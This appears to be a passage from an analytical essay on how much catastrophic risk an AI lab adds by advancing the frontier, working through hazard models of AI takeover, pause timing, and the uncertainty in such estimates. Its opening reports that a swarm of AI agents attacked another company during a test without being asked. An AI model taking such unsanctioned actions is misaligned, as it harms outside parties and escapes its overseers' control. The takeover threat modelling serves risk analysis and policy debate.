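Events in 2026 support both possibilities. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without being asked to. Amodei gives this as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. He says the White House has since backed steps similar to his first proposal, to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. But Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook",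 even though the hacks had made the danger real to many people. Amodei also concedes, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that passing laws can take time. Visible danger seems to have sped up voluntary measures more than binding ones.

If half the value of time comes from governments, and their response depends only on visible capability, then an advance loses only the other half. At 3 points of risk a year, each month of advance would then add 0.125 points instead of 0.25.

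The value of time also depends on who is ahead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Domestic rules could therefore gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. If Anthropic's advance widens the American lead, it may give the government more room to slow down later. But if Chinese companies copy or steal the advance, both countries reach the same capabilities sooner. The forecasters think theft is a serious risk because American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign government.

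In his paper on international agreements, Gan finds that slowing down at the wrong time can backfire when a rival keeps racing. A monthly limit on risk, or a rule against using the newest models for AI research, lowers the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the chance for the world. Both measures slow the leader most near the end, so the rival catches up when AI is already very dangerous. So the late months that the AI Futures Project values most are also the riskiest to use for slowing down if nobody has restrained the rival.

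### A model in which danger builds up

Gan has also worked out what a month of delay is worth. His model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) covers the same takeoff period as his racing model. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and the hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (danger of the current model + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

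The current model adds danger for as long as people use it. Training a stronger model adds danger at each step because nobody knows the new model's properties, and the amount depends on how far capability rises. Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard. The hazard therefore grows when capability rises faster than safety research advances, and shrinks when research catches up. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

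Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which makes H about 1.39. He assumes that most of the danger comes late, with three-quarters of the total hazard falling in the last three months. The hazard rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, a rate that would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe within one month.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan infers it from another judgement in the same example, that limits on risk could cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. He models those limits as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues and the supply of chips does not grow. To get 40%, each month of research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

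A month of pause is then worth

value = (knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Multiplying by the 25% chance of surviving a full-speed takeoff converts it to probability, nearly 3 percentage points for the first month. The total for the year is 35 points.

The value of pausing falls as the takeoff goes on. After about month 16 it is negative, because the current model is already so dangerous that using it during the pause adds more risk than the research removes. Gan's result assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that early knowledge fully protects later models, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the AI Futures Project's view that late months are worth more. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge goes out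 of date, the best time to start a year's pause moves from the beginning to month 9. Starting in month 9 would then lower the risk by only 3 more points than starting at the beginning.

The next table applies Gan's formula to a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff, using different inputs. The last three rows use lower estimates of the full-speed risk. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%.

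| Risk at full speed | Productivity of safety research | Risk after a year's pause | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Twice Gan's figure | 17% | 58 points |
| 75% | Gan's figure | 40% | 35 points |
| 75% | Half | 57% | 18 points |
| 75% | A tenth | 72% | 3 points |
| 75% | None | 76% | −0.7 points |
| 25% | Gan's figure | 10% | 15 points |
| 10% | Gan's figure | 4% | 6 points |
| 5% | Gan's figure | 2% | 3 points |

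Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and safety research is nearly useless values a year at about 3 points, the same as someone who thinks AI is fairly safe and the research works well. If the research is completely useless, a pause slightly raises the risk, because it adds a year of exposure to the current model without producing any useful knowledge.

Gan wrote the paper mainly to ask whether a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly danger and a limit on delay. The cap in his example is a hazard of 0.049 a month for the whole industry, and the limit is 12 months, the time the rival needs to catch up. He works out the minimum time as follows:

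1. Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model in use would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap.
2. Cutting a hazard by a factor of 57 takes 5.8 halvings.
3. If every chip went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole job would take about 17 months.
4. The takeoff can last 30 months at most, 18 at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay.

If research were only 57% as productive as Gan's figure, it would take all 30 months and leave no chips for building the final model. Below that level, no rule can satisfy both conditions. Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of his figure. The lab does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has many more chips, so development needs only an eighth of them instead of half, and the rest go to safety research.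 At the 69% level, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get no AI services from the lab for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years.

The model has limits when used to estimate how much an advance changes risk. Gan took the 75% and the 40% from a passage offered "for the sake of example". He assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. Most importantly, he estimates the value of a month added to the takeoff, whereas a lab that speeds up progress today removes a month from the years before the takeoff. The two months are worth the same only if research done now is as productive as research done during the takeoff and protects later models equally well. If research done now is a fifth as useful, a year is worth about 7 percentage points instead of 35.

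### What others say a year is worth

Few people other than Gan have estimated how much delay would reduce catastrophic risk. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on alignment. He also wants to use the time for better testing, research into what happens inside models, and running the companies more carefully. He gives no figure. His claim could mean that two years would halve a 10% risk, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points a year, or that one year would halve a 25% risk, a reduction of 12.5 points a year.

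The AI Futures Project's drop in risk from 75% to 40% implies about 35 points for roughly a year, but the figures are rough. The forecasters say the 40% corresponds to about 1% a month from each of three companies. At that rate, the risk would reach 40% after only 17 months and nearly 60% over a 30-month takeoff.

Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, thinks a year or two of slowdown is far too little. Amodei had written that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that this requires many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. He doesn't expect anyone to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system within a year or two, even with AI helping the research. His view is compatible with a large benefit from the first year, since a fall in risk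 from 75% to 40% still leaves a great deal of risk. But it implies that extra time stays valuable for many years, while Amodei's optimism implies that most of the benefit comes early.

Anthropic's actions imply that it is willing to wait much less. In November 2026, the company said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because Anthropic can keep using its older models. The wait shows how much delay the company will accept on its own while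 rivals continue, but not how much it thinks a year is worth, because the company called the wait an experiment and a first small step.

### Could an earlier arrival cost nothing, or even help?

So far, advancing the frontier has nearly always raised the risk. One reason it might not is that holding AI back builds up an overhang. The AI Futures Project worries that chips left idle under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

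Gan's model gives the opposite result when safety research yields nothing and chips keep multiplying during a 12-month pause at the start. The lab resumes with far more chips and spends less time with each dangerous model, so the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts after month 13, the extra waiting outweighs this gain. The result depends on Gan's assumption that a step in capability is equally dangerous however fast a lab takes it. If hurried steps are more dangerous, as seems likely when testing takes time, the extra chips could make the pause harmful.

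An advance might also offset the risk it adds if it puts a more careful developer in front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits the tension in Anthropic's strategy. He thinks a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Under the formula, at 3 points a year, a lasting one-month advance adds 0.25 points of risk. Suppose that catastrophe is 5 points less likely if Anthropic reaches the dangerous level first than if its most likely replacement does. The advance then breaks even if it raises Anthropic's chance of being first by 5 percentage points. A four-month advance would have to raise it by 20 percentage points.

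Those requirements are modest, but both inputs are hard to defend. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's models would be 5 points safer at that level, and if rivals speed up in response, Anthropic may accelerate the frontier without gaining a lead. The calculation also depends on the most careful lab staying careful under pressure, but Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when its competitors raced ahead.

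Delay also means that some people die who would otherwise have lived. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. In his November essay, he gives this as one reason a full pause is undesirable, along with the danger that authoritarian states would build the technology first.

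About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If powerful AI immediately prevented all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would cause as many expected deaths as a 0.75-percentage-point rise in the chance that everyone dies. For people alive today, waiting saves lives in expectation only if each year of delay lowers that chance by more than 0.75 points. If AI prevented only a quarter of deaths, the threshold would be about 0.2 points.

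Every value in this section's first table is above that threshold, though someone who thinks the total risk is below 1% would put the value of time below it. A catastrophe would take more years of life from the average victim than disease does, because most people who die of disease are old. This strengthens the case for waiting, and counting future generations strengthens it more. The case is weaker if losing control of AI wouldn't kill everyone, since each percentage point of risk would then mean fewer expected deaths.

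In a 2026 working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the timing question for people alive now. According to Gan, who builds on the paper, Bostrom also weighs the safety gained by waiting against the exposure it adds. Bostrom finds that a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one, and lists an overhang of computing power among the ways a pause can go wrong.

### How the errors multiply

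Each factor in the conversion is uncertain, and the uncertainties multiply. Suppose the advance is between one week and four months, persistence is between 10% and 100%, and the value of time is between 1 and 10 points a year. Combining the lowest values gives 0.002 points of extra risk, and combining the highest gives 3.3, about 1,700 times as much.

The three factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If we treat the ranges as 90% intervals, assume that the errors are independent, and take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the central estimate is 0.08 points, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.7. The top of that interval is still 76 times the bottom. Knowing the value of time exactly would reduce that ratio only to about 39, because the other two factors would still be uncertain.

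The average of this lopsided distribution is about 0.19 points, more than twice the central estimate, because a few bad cases contribute most of the expected harm. Someone deciding whether an advance is acceptable should use the average, even though the true value is more likely to be below it.

The errors aren't really independent either. If dangerous systems are close, more of an advance survives until they arrive, and each month is probably worth more as well. Suppose there are two equally likely cases for a one-month advance:

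| | Persistence | Value of time | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems in one year | 58% | 10 points a year | 0.48 points |
| Dangerous systems in three years | 4% | 1 point a year | 0.003 points |
| Average of the two cases | 31% | 5.5 points a year | 0.24 points |

Multiplying the average persistence by the average value of time gives 0.14 points, which understates the expected harm by about two-fifths.

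Expected harm is lower if an earlier arrival might reduce the risk instead of raising it. If there is a one-in-four chance that it lowers the risk by as much as it would otherwise raise it, the expected harm falls by half. It falls to zero only if the two possibilities are equally likely, and the arguments about overhang and careful developers don't seem strong enough to justify even odds for an advance made now.
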